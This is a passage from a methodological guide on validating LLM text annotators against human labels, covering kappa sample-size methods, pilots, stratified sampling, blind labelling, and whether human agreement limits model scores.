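AgreeStat's *Cohen's Kappa Paradoxes Make Sample Size Calculation Impossible* argues that some patterns of ratings leave kappa's standard error above 0.3 however many items the researcher adds. This is true of patterns in which the label hardly ever appears. For example, if both annotators apply the label to one message, only one of them applies it to another, and neither applies it to the rest, the standard error stays near 0.31 as more unlabelled messages are added. But in a random sample from real data, more items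 normally bring more cases of the label, and the standard error falls. The argument is therefore a better reason to plan by the number of cases of a label than to give up planning.

### Published sample-size methods

Cantor (1996), in *Sample-Size Calculations for Cohen's Kappa*, turned the 1969 variance into tables. The researcher looks up a number Q for the expected kappa and the rate at which each annotator will say yes, then divides it by the square of the desired standard error to get the number of subjects. In one of his examples, two observers each expect to see a behaviour in 30% of subjects. For an 80% interval of ±0.10, he uses a Q of 1.0 and gets 165 subjects. His table of maximum values lists 1.07 for this case, which would require 176 subjects, or about 410 for a 95% interval of the same width.

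Cantor's method lets the two annotators use a label at different rates. Flack, Afifi and Lachenbruch (1988), in *Sample size determinations for the two rater kappa statistic*, assume equal rates, but their method also handles more than two categories. With three or more categories, the rates and kappa no longer determine the variance, so Flack and colleagues use the largest possible variance, which can make the sample bigger than necessary. Cesana and Antonelli (2026), in *Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for the Precision and the Testing*, propose models that give smaller or equal samples with three or more categories. For yes/no labels, the two methods give the same results. Since a multi-label codebook consists of yes/no labels, the simpler methods are enough.

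Researchers can look up a sample size in Sim and Wright's *The kappa statistic in reliability studies* (2005) or in the longer tables of Bujang and Baharum's *Guidelines of the minimum sample size requirements for Cohen's Kappa* (2017). Both sets of tables are for hypothesis tests, so the number depends on which kappa the researcher wants to rule out. For a yes/no label that applies to half of the items, Bujang and Baharum give 47 items to distinguish a kappa of 0.4 from 0, and 563 to distinguish 0.6 from 0.5. The 47 items are enough only to show that the annotators agree better than chance. Cesana and Antonelli consider a null value of 0 uninteresting, and think the null value should be the lowest acceptable agreement, at least 0.4.

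Bujang and Baharum also advise doubling the sample when some categories are more common than others, but in one of their own examples doubling is far from enough. Distinguishing 0.4 from 0.3 takes 272 items when seven categories are equally common and 2,547 when one of them holds 94% of the items. Cesana and Antonelli call the advice too generic and recommend calculating the sample size from the expected category frequencies.

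For yes/no labels from several annotators, *Sample Size Requirements for Interval Estimation of the Kappa Statistic* gives the numbers of items and annotators that should keep the lower end of kappa's confidence interval above a chosen value.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* calculates that a bootstrap sample needs at least 32 items to estimate an alpha of 0.8, but it sets z to 0.95, which appears to be the confidence level itself. The z value for 95% confidence is 1.645 for a one-sided limit and 1.96 for a two-sided interval. Because the sample size grows with the square of z, the minimum should be three to four times as large.

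The sample-size formula for a given interval width uses the expected spread. Cesana and Antonelli point out that the real sample will have a larger spread about half of the time, which makes the interval too wide. They recommend raising *n* until the chance of reaching the target width is at least 80%. In the Jaccard example, that takes roughly 60 messages instead of 54.

### Finding the sample size from a pilot

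No formula covers every metric, but a pilot with the bootstrap works for all of them:

1. Draw about 50 items at random from the texts the model will label, and have the model and at least two people label them.
2. From these items, draw samples of 50, 100, 200 and 400 with replacement, several thousand of each, and compute the score every time.
3. Plot the half-width of the 95% interval against the sample size.
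4. Find the smallest sample that reaches the target, and add some items in case the pilot was unusually uniform.
5. Label that many items, recompute the interval, and continue in batches if it is still too wide.

The draws are deliberately larger than the pilot here, because they predict what a larger study would find.

The eight messages can substitute for a pilot. The first three score columns give half-widths estimated by resampling them, with a small correction because resampling so few items understates the spread. The last column uses the 1969 variance because eight messages are too few to include enough examples of a label that applies to 5% of items.

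| Items | Mean Jaccard, Human 1 and model | Micro-F1, Human 1 and model | Jaccard difference, model minus humans | Kappa of 0.6 on a 5% label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 400 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 800 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

A researcher who only needs mean Jaccard could stop at 100 or 200 items, but one who has to report kappa for each label would still have a nearly useless estimate for the rare label at 400.

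A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the sample size needed. With eight pilot messages, the number needed to estimate mean Jaccard to ±0.10 could be anywhere from about 25 to 97. A pilot of 50 messages with the same spread of scores would narrow that range to about 38 to 83. The pilot items can count towards the final sample only if the codebook and prompt stay the same afterwards.

The decision to stop labelling should depend only on the width of the confidence interval, because a researcher who keeps adding batches until the model's score passes the threshold will sometimes see it pass by luck.

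### Oversampling rare labels

Since precision depends on the number of cases, a researcher can save work by using stratified sampling. The researcher divides the items into groups (strata) using something known about all of them, such as the model's own labels, and samples more heavily from the groups where cases are likely to be. Each sampled item then gets a weight equal to one divided by its probability of selection.

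The weights can change the result substantially. Suppose the model has labelled 10,000 messages and assigned E, for emotion, to 300 of them. People check 100 of those 300 and 100 of the other 9,700. In the first hundred, they agree with the model on 80. In the second, they find two emotional messages that the model missed.

| | Sampled | Weight | Estimated in all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and people say E | 80 | 3 | 240 |
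| Only the model says E | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Only the people say E | 2 | 97 | 194 |

Weighting lowers the model's recall from 80/82 = 0.98 to 240/434 = 0.55, because each missed message represents 97 messages. F1 falls from 0.88 to 0.65, but precision stays at 0.80 because it depends only on the messages that the model marked. *Efficient Estimation and Evaluation of Prediction Rules in Semi-Supervised Settings* (2020) also found in simulations that accuracy estimates from stratified samples are valid only with such weights.

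The researcher has to apply the weights to the counts before computing F1. Averaging the two groups' F1 scores would not work here, because the model marked nothing in the larger group and its F1 there is 0. A bootstrap should also resample each group separately and keep the weights.

Two missed messages out of 100 are still very weak evidence. The 95% interval for that share runs from 0.5% to 7%, which puts recall between 0.26 and 0.82. It would be better to split the 9,700 messages further and have people check a larger share of the ones most likely to be errors. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) did this to study which official texts concern research funding. Three LLMs read every text, and their votes divided the texts into six groups, from unanimous yes to unanimous no. The sampling also favoured texts about larger sums and included every text about the 71 largest grants and commitments.

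*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains why a poor model is good enough to form the groups. People still judge every sampled item and the weights restore the right proportions, so a bad grouping makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. The estimate is unbiased only if every item has some chance of being selected. A researcher who checks only the messages the model marked learns nothing about the ones it missed.

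The savings from stratifying depend on the task. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulated a search for paragraphs about wages, which make up a small share of its collection. It sampled 60 paragraphs from each of ten groups based on the model's predicted probability. The F1 scores had a spread of 0.021, compared with 0.030 for random samples. Kim's gains are smaller because she estimates the average human rating instead of the score on a rare label. Where the model predicts human ratings very well on one kind of item and very poorly on another, giving more human reviews to the difficult kind reduces the number of reviews needed by up to 12.9%. With a moderate gap, the reduction is barely 2%.

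Kim also proposes keeping the human labels after the validation and using them to correct the final estimate. Researchers usually discard them and analyse the model's labels alone. Suppose a study needs the precision that 200 human ratings would give, and the model's ratings explain 70% of the variation in the human ones. If the model rates 2,000 items, 65 human ratings, drawn at random, are enough. More model ratings would help little, because the number of human ratings can't fall below 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60. The 70% has to come from a pilot, and if the pilot overestimates it, the study will be too small.

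### More annotators or more items

With a fixed number of human labels, labelling more items usually gives a more precise estimate of the average agreement between the model and the humans than having more people label each item. In the example, scoring the model against one human gives a standard deviation of about 0.35 per message. Averaging over both humans lowers it only to 0.30, because both tend to differ from the model on the same messages. With 100 human labels, the confidence interval therefore has a half-width of 0.07 if each label goes to a different message, and 0.08 if two people label the same 50 messages.

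*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found a similar pattern when it predicted how a group of annotators would label emotions in conversations. Spreading the labels over more items did better than concentrating them on fewer in all 15 budgets it simulated, and the advantage was statistically significant in 14. Extra labels on the same item also helped, but less each time. In one dataset, the first additional label reduced the prediction error by 0.58 and the next by 0.22. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt that also favours new items when the budget is large, under certain assumptions about yes/no comparisons.

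Measuring human–human agreement requires at least two people to label the same items. Many studies have one person label everything and a second person label a part. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert labelled 320 chatbot responses and another relabelled 100 of them. On the study's hardest distinction, the outcome of a disputed claim, kappa was 0.52 between the model and a human and 0.54 between the two humans. According to the paper, the similar scores suggest that the distinction is difficult for everyone. With only 100 responses, however, the margin of error on the human–human kappa is roughly 0.15, which limits how precisely the two scores can be compared. A researcher whose decision depends on the difference between them should have two people label every item.

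Adding annotators helps when the conclusion is about people in general. The model agrees more with Human 1 than with Human 2, and labelling thousands of messages would not show which of the two is more typical. One strength of the car study by Ventirozos and colleagues is that its human–human comparisons came from 40 different annotators instead of one fixed pair.

A reliable comparison of two systems can require many raters. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* took account of each rater's habits across items, its calculated best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed total number of responses, collecting up to 100 responses per item could make comparisons more reproducible than labelling more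 items. Both studies treat differences between people as part of what they measure, as in judgements of whether a remark is offensive. For labels such as "concerns computer code", where most disagreements come from the codebook, the money is better spent on two or three careful annotators and more items.

### What 90 comparisons can show

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge how often chatbots break a set of design rules, for example by flattering users or failing to say that they are AI. To check the judge, six people worked in three pairs, each pair labelling 30 responses, giving 90 human–human comparisons and 180 between the judge and a human. The humans agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76), and the judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71). Huang and colleagues conclude that the judge is about as consistent with people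 as people are with each other.

The paper gives no intervals, but the simple formula supplies them. A kappa of 0.76 with 88.9% agreement implies an expected agreement of 0.537, so

SE = √(0.889 × 0.111 / 90) / 0.463 = 0.072

and the 95% interval is 0.62 to 0.90. For the judge it is 0.60 to 0.82, and probably somewhat wider, because each of its verdicts counts twice.

The humans' kappa is 0.05 higher than the judge's. The margin of error on this difference is about 0.18 if the errors in the two kappas are independent, and about 0.13 if they have a correlation of 0.5, as in the chat messages. Even with the smaller margin, the judge could be anywhere from 0.18 worse than a human to 0.08 better. Showing that the judge is at most 0.10 worse would take roughly 230 to 450 responses if the true difference were zero, and about four times as many if the judge were 0.05 worse.

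The kappas of the three pairs of annotators were 0.70, 0.93 and 0.63. The pair with 0.93 disagreed on one response out of 30 and the pair with 0.63 disagreed on five, so the large gap in kappa corresponds to a difference of only four responses.

Huang and colleagues then ran a larger study, with 20 new responses for each of the nine rules. The humans' kappa was 0.73 and the judge's was 0.65. The gap of 0.08 has a margin of error of 0.09 to 0.13, so it could still be zero, but near-equality now looks less likely than it did at first. On flattery, the humans agreed on 90% of the 20 responses (interval 70% to 97%), while all three judges reached only 65–70%. The judges were compared with the same human labels, so their results are not independent. The flattery gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

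Taking 20 responses per rule oversamples the rarer rules, because some rules account for three times as many checks in the benchmark as others. Weighting each rule by its actual share lowers the judge's agreement from 82.2% to 81.2%, and the humans' from 86.7% to 86.5%. The correction is small because the judge does not do consistently worse on the common rules.

### Collecting the labels

A large sample cannot make up for annotators who have influenced one another or seen the model's answers, so the researcher should compute agreement before anyone discusses the disagreements. In *IncompeBench*, three people listened to the songs without seeing the model's labels, which is good practice. But the paper reports unanimous agreement after they had settled their differences, which does not show how often they disagreed at first.

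Researchers may want to show annotators the model's labels, because checking an answer seems quicker than producing one. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects annotation. Their experiment, with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations, was preregistered, meaning that they published their plan before collecting the data. The main task was to label 200 quotes from community discussions about COVID-19 and vaccines in New York, using 20 labels, any number of which could apply. Five crowd workers labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels as a list, as a list described as coming from AI, or as highlighted answers in the form.

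| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that at least three of five workers also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Share that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the workers' labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The F1 of 0.79 comes from the group that saw a plain list. The same model, with the same labels, appeared far better only because the people checking it had seen its answers. This error of 0.32 is larger than almost any sampling error discussed so far, and a confidence interval would not reveal it. Comparing the model's agreement with humans to human–human agreement doesn't reveal it either, because human–human agreement also rises when everyone sees the same suggestions.

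Workers who saw suggestions were slower than those who did not, possibly because they had to answer an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. They also reported more confidence in their answers, but did no better or worse on the questions that tested whether they understood the task.

Schroeder and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, whose F1 also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79, when people had seen its labels. GPT-4 and Llama had an F1 of only 0.62 with each other, so each group of workers seems to have moved towards the model it saw. If the suggestions had simply helped people notice labels they would have missed, different models should have led people to similar answers.

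The suggestions also changed the results a researcher would have reported. Without them, "basing decisions on data" had 4 quotes and was the least common personal motive for getting vaccinated, but with GPT-4's list it had 19 and tied for second.

Both models are old, the task was subjective, and the annotators were crowd workers. Experts may be less influenced by a model's suggestions, and a stronger model would make fewer errors for annotators to copy, but neither possibility justifies skipping blind labelling in a validation.

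In their study of emotions in Polish texts, Langner and colleagues instead had people correct the model's labels. Two people first did this for 40 texts, and agreement was 70–80%. When they labelled without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers returned to correcting for another 160 texts. Forty texts are too few to rule out a bias of several points. If blind labelling is too expensive for the whole sample, it would be safer to label fewer texts blind than more texts with the answers visible.

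The researcher should also keep the validation items separate from those used to develop the prompt, the codebook and any worked examples. Huang and colleagues adjusted their rules until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading. The annotators were members of their research group and may have shared that reading. This may partly explain why, in the larger study, Claude reached a kappa of 0.65 with them and GPT-5.4 only 0.44 with the same wording. Annotators from outside the group would be a fairer test of whether the written rules are enough.

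The researcher should then keep the prompt, model version and settings the same for the full dataset, though small departures are easy to make. When Huang and colleagues added four newer chatbots, they could not read the judge's answer on 674 of 12,588 checks, so they repeated those checks with a different prompt. The agreement study doesn't cover that prompt, which affects only about 5% of the checks. Model versions can also disappear. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had written some of their responses, was no longer available for a later experiment, so they had to substitute a newer version. A researcher who saves every output can at least recompute the agreement scores after the model is gone.

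## Is human agreement a ceiling for the model?

Many researchers use human–human agreement to interpret a model's score, and also treat it as the highest score a model could reach. They reason that if two trained people give the same answer only 82% of the time, no model can match either of them more often than that. In *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (November 2026), Azamnouri, Le and colleagues had two people and a language model label job adverts for the skills employers asked for. They described agreement between the two people as "the upper bound of achievable reliability".

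Human–human agreement is an indispensable reference point. A model–human kappa of 0.40 is disappointing if the humans reach 0.80 with each other, and unremarkable if they reach 0.42. But the claim that human agreement is a strict ceiling is false. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, write this claim formally as an inequality: the score between two annotators is always at least as high as the model's average score with the two of them. Believing it can be expensive. Richie and colleagues give the example of SimLex-999, a collection of human ratings of word similarity. Its developers paid for new ratings partly because models had reached human agreement on the older collections, which they took to mean that those collections could no longer guide improvements.

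### The real limit

The chat messages provide a counterexample to the inequality. The two humans' labels have a mean Jaccard of 0.625. A model that copied Human 1 would score 1 with Human 1 and 0.625 with Human 2, an average of 0.813. A model that matched Human 1 on some messages and Human 2 on the others would get the same average.

The model's average agreement with the humans has a limit, but it is higher than the humans' agreement with each other. One minus Jaccard behaves like a distance, so the model's distances from the two humans must add up to at least the distance between them. The humans are 0.375 apart, so the model's average distance from them is at least 0.188. Its average score therefore cannot exceed 0.813, which is halfway between the humans' score and 1. The same rule holds for percentage agreement, and for any number of humans if the researcher averages over all the pairs.

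### What an errorless annotator would score

A model can beat the humans without copying any of them. Suppose a label applies to half of the items, and two humans each give the right answer 90% of the time, with independent errors. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%. Chance agreement is 50%, so their kappa is (0.82 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.64.

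An annotator who is always right agrees with each human whenever that human is right, which is 90% of the time. The kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80, the square root of the 0.64 between two humans. It is higher because only one person's errors can cause a disagreement, whereas two humans can disagree when either is wrong.

More generally, if a human is right with probability *a* and the model with probability *m*, their kappa on this balanced label is

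κ = (2m − 1)(2a − 1)

With humans who are right 90% of the time, this gives:

| Model's accuracy | Agreement with each human | Kappa with each human |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 0.48 |
| 85% | 78% | 0.56 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 86% | 0.72 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.80 |

The model scores above the humans' 0.64 whenever it is more accurate than they are.

Label balance matters little. If a label applies to 10% of items and each human is right 95% of the time, both on items with it and on items without it, the humans' kappa with each other is 0.61 and the errorless annotator's kappa with each human is 0.76, slightly below 0.78, the square root of 0.61. The other two assumptions, that every item has a right answer and that the humans make their mistakes independently, matter more.

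### When the humans do set a practical limit

Human labellers often make the same mistakes. Suppose again that two humans are each right 90% of the time, but that both are wrong on a share *c* of the items. On a yes/no label, they give the same answer when both are wrong, so they agree on 80% + 2*c* of the items. If their errors are independent, *c* is 1% and they agree 82% of the time. If they share more than half of their errors, *c* is above 5% and they agree more than 90% of the time. An annotator who is always right agrees with each of them only 90% of the time, which is less often than they agree with each other.

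Shared conventions have the same effect. The two annotators in Azamnouri and colleagues' study agreed on definitions before they started. They decided, for example, that an advert with "manager" in the job title asks for both collaboration and communication skills. A model that wasn't given this rule would disagree with both of them on many such adverts, even if its reading was sensible.

The human annotators reached a kappa of 0.966 for collaboration and 0.913 for communication on 500 adverts, while the four models tested reached between 0.41 and 0.75. Conventions may explain part of this gap, but the models also made plain errors, such as citing phrases that were not in the advert or treating teamwork as evidence of communication. All four models were open-weight, and the small Llama-3.1-8B did best on collaboration, so a current model would probably do better.

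When humans agree this closely, a model has little room to score higher. If errors are independent, even an annotator who was always right would reach only about 0.98, the square root of 0.966, so treating human agreement as a ceiling is not far wrong here. Treating it as a ceiling does the most harm when humans agree moderately or poorly.

### Published counterexamples and mismatched metrics

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, used a professional literature search service to look for the origin of the claim that human agreement is a ceiling on machine performance. They found six papers that made the claim, some by prominent researchers, but none cited a source. They also found six papers reporting 20 systems that scored above human agreement, on tasks such as finding medical terms in clinical notes and detecting deception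 in recordings of trials. The systems' median score was 0.836, compared with a median human agreement of 0.75.

These 20 systems are weaker evidence than they look, because their scores are F1 or precision, while the human agreement is often kappa, which is lower than F1 on the same labels. In the example above, the model that is right 85% of the time is worse than either human, and its F1 with each of them (0.78) is below their F1 with each other (0.82). It appears to exceed the human ceiling if its F1 is compared with the humans' kappa of 0.64.

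On the chat messages, the model leads the humans by only about 0.01 when both are scored with the same metric. The model's average Micro-F1 with the humans is 0.714, against 0.70 for the humans, and its kappa is 0.613, against their pooled kappa of 0.60. Comparing the model's Micro-F1 with the humans' kappa again exaggerates the lead, this time to 0.11.

Boguslav and Cohen defend the comparison by arguing that kappa approaches F1 when there are very many shared negatives. That is true of marking medical terms in a document, but not of sorting items into a few common categories. The objection doesn't rule out all 20 systems. In a shared task on clinical notes, several systems matched or beat the agreement between two annotators, and a few beat the agreement between the annotators and the adjudicator who settled their disagreements.

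Boguslav and Cohen also argue that the results are not noise, because systems scored higher on tasks where humans agreed more. The correlation was 0.81 among the 20 systems, but it would appear even if systems outscored humans only by luck, since hard tasks lower both scores. It supports using human agreement as a reference but provides little evidence about whether models can exceed it.

### Simulations

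Richie and colleagues avoided the mismatch by simulating annotators and scoring everyone with the same metrics. In their simplest experiment, each item is a single number, and two annotators say yes with a probability that rises with that number. Each annotator labels half of 1,000 training items, and a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, is trained on the combined labels. Both annotators and the classifier then label 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, the classifier's F1 with the annotators averaged 0.67, compared with 0.58 between the annotators. The corresponding kappa scores were about 0.35 and 0.16.

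The classifier beats the human annotators because it always gives the more probable answer, while they sometimes give the less probable one. Its advantage comes only from this consistency, since the experiment has no right answer beyond the probabilities.

Their larger experiment varied how strict and how consistent the annotators were, how much relevant information the classifier lacked, and whether its answers were noisy. The classifier beat human agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. In all eight exceptions, the annotators used information that the classifier did not have, and in seven its answers were also noisy. In the eighth, the two annotators were very consistent and applied exactly the same standard.

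When one annotator applied the label more readily than the other, the classifier learned a threshold between theirs, so it agreed with each of them more than they agreed with each other. This advantage grew with the difference between the annotators.

These classifiers learned from the annotators' own labels, whereas an LLM usually works from a written codebook. The LLM may have learned a typical reading of the words in training, which would place its labels between those of two annotators with idiosyncratic readings, or it may misread the codebook in a way that neither annotator does. The simulations show that a model can exceed human agreement under ordinary conditions, but whether a particular LLM does so has to be tested on data.

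### Inferring accuracy from agreement

If a model can exceed human agreement by being more accurate, the agreement scores should reveal something about accuracy, even without an answer key. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, turn this idea into a method with two bounds:

- The average accuracy of the humans is at most the square root of their average pairwise agreement.
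- The accuracy of the model is at least its agreement with the humans' combined labels, such as a majority vote.

If the lower bound on the model's accuracy is above the upper bound on the humans' average accuracy, the model is more accurate than the average human. For the two humans who agree 82% of the time, the upper bound is √0.82 = 90.6%, just above their true accuracy of 90%.

Xu and colleagues applied this to two well-known datasets. SST contains film reviews labelled for sentiment, in a version with two classes and another with five. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and annotators judged whether one follows from the other. These are the results for the best model they list on each task:

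| Task | Highest possible human accuracy | Lowest possible model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SST, five classes | 0.660 | 0.591 |
| SST, two classes | 0.939 | 0.971 |
| SNLI | 0.879 | 0.919 |

They also computed a confidence score that accounts for the limited number of test items. The score is 0.62 for the two-class version of SST, which is weak, and above 0.999 for SNLI, which has over five times as many test items.

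The bound for humans assumes that an annotator is at least as likely as usual to be right on items that another annotator got right, which is plausible because some items are easier than others. The bound for the model assumes that when the combined human label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to choose the right label as any particular wrong one. This is doubtful when the model has learned from human labels, because it may have learned the humans' mistakes too. The models in the table were trained on data from the same kind of annotators.

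Xu and colleagues tested the assumptions on two tasks with known answers, in which annotators had to identify the most common colour or shape in a picture. Both assumptions held, but on the shape task the weaker of their two models was right on only 58% of the items that the combined human label had got wrong. They recommend collecting a small set of reliable answers to check the assumptions wherever possible. By "superhuman" they mean only better than the average annotator in the study, and the annotators in their picture tasks were online workers.

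### Majority votes as a reference

Many validations score the model against the humans' majority vote, then compare that score with the humans' agreement with each other. This comparison favours the model, because a majority vote is more accurate than the individual humans.

Suppose that three humans and a model all give the right answer 80% of the time on a balanced yes/no label, with independent errors. The majority of the three humans is right 90% of the time. The four annotators are equally good, but their scores differ:

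| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One human with another human | 68% | 0.36 |
| The model with the majority of three humans | 74% | 0.48 |
| One human with a majority that includes that human | 84% | 0.68 |

The model appears to beat the humans' 68% by six points when scored against the majority. The advantage grows with the number of humans. The model would score 77% against a panel of five and approach 80% against a very large panel.

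Comparing the model's agreement with the majority to each human's errs in the opposite direction, because the human's own vote helped decide the majority. An equally good model then seems ten points worse. The model gains a similar advantage if it has a vote, as in Azamnouri and colleagues' study, where the final labels are the majority of two humans and the model. The effect there would be tiny for collaboration, because the model's vote counts only where the humans disagree, and their kappa of 0.966 implies only about three such adverts in 500.

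The bias in favour of the model is visible in real data. Nakamura and colleagues scored 13 models against each of three humans, and then against the three humans' majority vote. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08 higher on average against the majority vote, with the same texts and model labels. Scoring a majority vote of the models against individual humans also raised alpha, by 0.07. A gain of this size could easily make a model that is slightly worse than a human seem slightly better.

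Majority votes have a further problem in multi-label tasks, because researchers usually take them one label at a time. If three humans label a message {F, W}, {F, A} and {W, A}, each label has two votes and the majority answer is {F, W, A}, a set that nobody chose. If they answer {F}, {W} and {A}, no label has a majority and the message gets no label.

A majority vote can still be a good choice for the final labels. The only problem is using it on just one side of the comparison.

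### Making the comparison fair

The comparison is fair if the model and the humans face the same task: the same metric, the same items and the same reference. The items matter because agreement depends on how hard they are, as in the study of car adverts. For the reference, the simplest solution is to leave one human out at a time:

1. Set aside one human's labels.
2. Score that human and the model against the labels of the remaining humans, on the same items.
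3. Repeat with each human in turn and average the results.

With four humans, the remaining three can form a majority. In the example where everyone is right 80% of the time, the human set aside and the model would both score 74%. With three humans, the remaining two can tie, so it is easier to score the human set aside and the model against each of them separately and average the results, which gives 68% for both. With two humans, the method is the same as the comparison already made for the chat messages. The difference between the two scores needs a confidence interval and, if the researcher wants to replace human annotators, a formal test.

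### How recent models compare

Nakamura and colleagues made this kind of comparison on a large scale. They took one yes/no label from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text concerns taxes or contains moral rhetoric, and drew 100 texts from each. The three of them and 13 models, from Mistral 7B (2024) to GPT-5.5 (2026), labelled all the texts with the same codebooks. They then split the studies into two equal groups by how well the humans had agreed:

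| | Humans with each other | Models with the humans (except Mistral 7B) | An errorless annotator, assuming independent human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 | about 0.78 |
| Seven studies with lower agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 | about 0.5 |

The first two columns are average alphas, and the last is the average square root of the humans' alpha in each study. In the group with lower agreement, all 12 models scored above the humans, which would be impossible if human agreement were a ceiling. In the group with higher agreement, the models ranged from clearly below the humans to slightly above them.

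The models' lead in the lower group does not show that they were right more often, because an annotator that was merely consistent, or that applied a middling standard, could achieve the same lead. When the humans split two to one, the models agreed with the majority about two-thirds of the time, which fits either explanation.

A trained team would have been harder to match than these three humans. GPT-5.5 had also helped to write the codebooks from the published articles, which may have made them easier for models to follow. Nakamura and colleagues checked for this with three other studies whose codebooks other researchers had developed. In one, which asked whether a sentence contained nostalgic rhetoric, the original coders had an alpha of 0.56 with each other, and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.54 with them. In another, which had three categories, the figures were 0.45 and 0.44.

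The third study, on political violence in Pakistan, had 12 categories. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 reached agreement of 0.67 and 0.64 with the original labels, while the three humans averaged 0.46. The models may have followed the long codebook more carefully than the humans did. They may also have seen some of the dataset in training, since it has been public for years.

Specialists also struggled with the texts on which the models disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues asked five political scientists to label 20 texts each from the studies on climate security and fiscal policy, half of them easy for the models and half hard. On the easy texts, the specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time and with the models 90%. On the hard ones, the figures were 60% and 56%. Crowd workers agreed with the specialists on only 68% of the easy texts.

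The developers of *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* ran a smaller check before deciding which annotators to use as the reference for their web pages. Six people, in two groups of three, labelled 1,150 documents for subject, document type, depth of reasoning and level of education. Each group labelled half of the documents, and two models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, labelled them too. The table gives each person's kappa, averaged over the four kinds of label:

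| Person | With the two others in the group (average) | With Claude Sonnet 3.5 | With DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| E | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| F | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

All six people agreed more with both models than with either of their human colleagues. Kappa between humans ranged from 0.38 to 0.54, and kappa between the two models was 0.81.

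The developers concluded that LLMs could replace people as reference annotators, and measured their smaller models against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The check only partly supports that choice. It shows that the models were closer to the centre of the group than the average person was, on the study's lenient version of kappa. It does not show that the models labelled the documents correctly, or that six other people with better training would have agreed so little. When judging how much reasoning a page contains, models could also share a standard that differs from the one the developers intended.

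### When the humans' kappa is low

Low human agreement makes the model's score hard to interpret in either direction. This table shows how kappa on a balanced yes/no label depends on the humans' accuracy, if their errors are independent:

| Humans' accuracy | Kappa between two humans | Kappa between a human and an errorless annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
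| 70% | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 0.20 |

If human annotators reach a kappa of 0.16, a model that also reaches 0.16 has matched them but may be wrong on 30% of the items. A model that reaches 0.40 looks weak but could be labelling every item correctly. So a researcher should not accept a model because it matches a low human kappa, or reject it because its own kappa is low.

Unreliable labels also make it harder to tell models apart. If the human labellers are right 95% of the time, models with accuracies of 80% and 90% would have kappas of 0.54 and 0.72. If the labellers are right 70% of the time, the kappas would be 0.24 and 0.32, and a researcher would need about five times as many items to detect the smaller difference.

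The next step is to find out why the humans disagree, since a rare label, one unusual annotator and a vague codebook need different remedies. Rare labels helped lower alpha in four of Nakamura and colleagues' studies, where the humans agreed on more than 85% of the texts but had an alpha below 0.45. If the codebook is the problem, it should be revised, and the humans and the model should then label a new sample with the revised version.

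Adding annotators helps when their disagreements come from random error. If five people are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. When the text supports two readings, extra votes only show which reading is more popular.

Some labels will stay contested after all this. For these, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting the share of texts with the label as a range, calculated once as if no contested text had the label and once as if all of them did. If 150 of 1,000 messages clearly ask for advice and another 80 could be read either way, the share asking for advice is between 15% and 23%. To avoid reading every text, they use disagreement among several models to guess which texts are contested, then correct the guess with a random sample that people have checked. If the range is too wide to answer the research question, the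 researcher needs a different label, because a better model would not narrow the range.

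## Testing whether the model can stand in for a human annotator

Leaving out one human at a time shows how far the model falls short of a person, but the researcher still has to decide whether the shortfall is small enough to use the model instead. Three published tests give a yes-or-no answer, but they differ in what they compare and how large a shortfall they accept.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

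A statistically non-significant difference between model–human and human–human agreement does not show that the model is as good as a person, though researchers sometimes conclude that it does. An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no difference, and a small study rarely produces evidence against that assumption.

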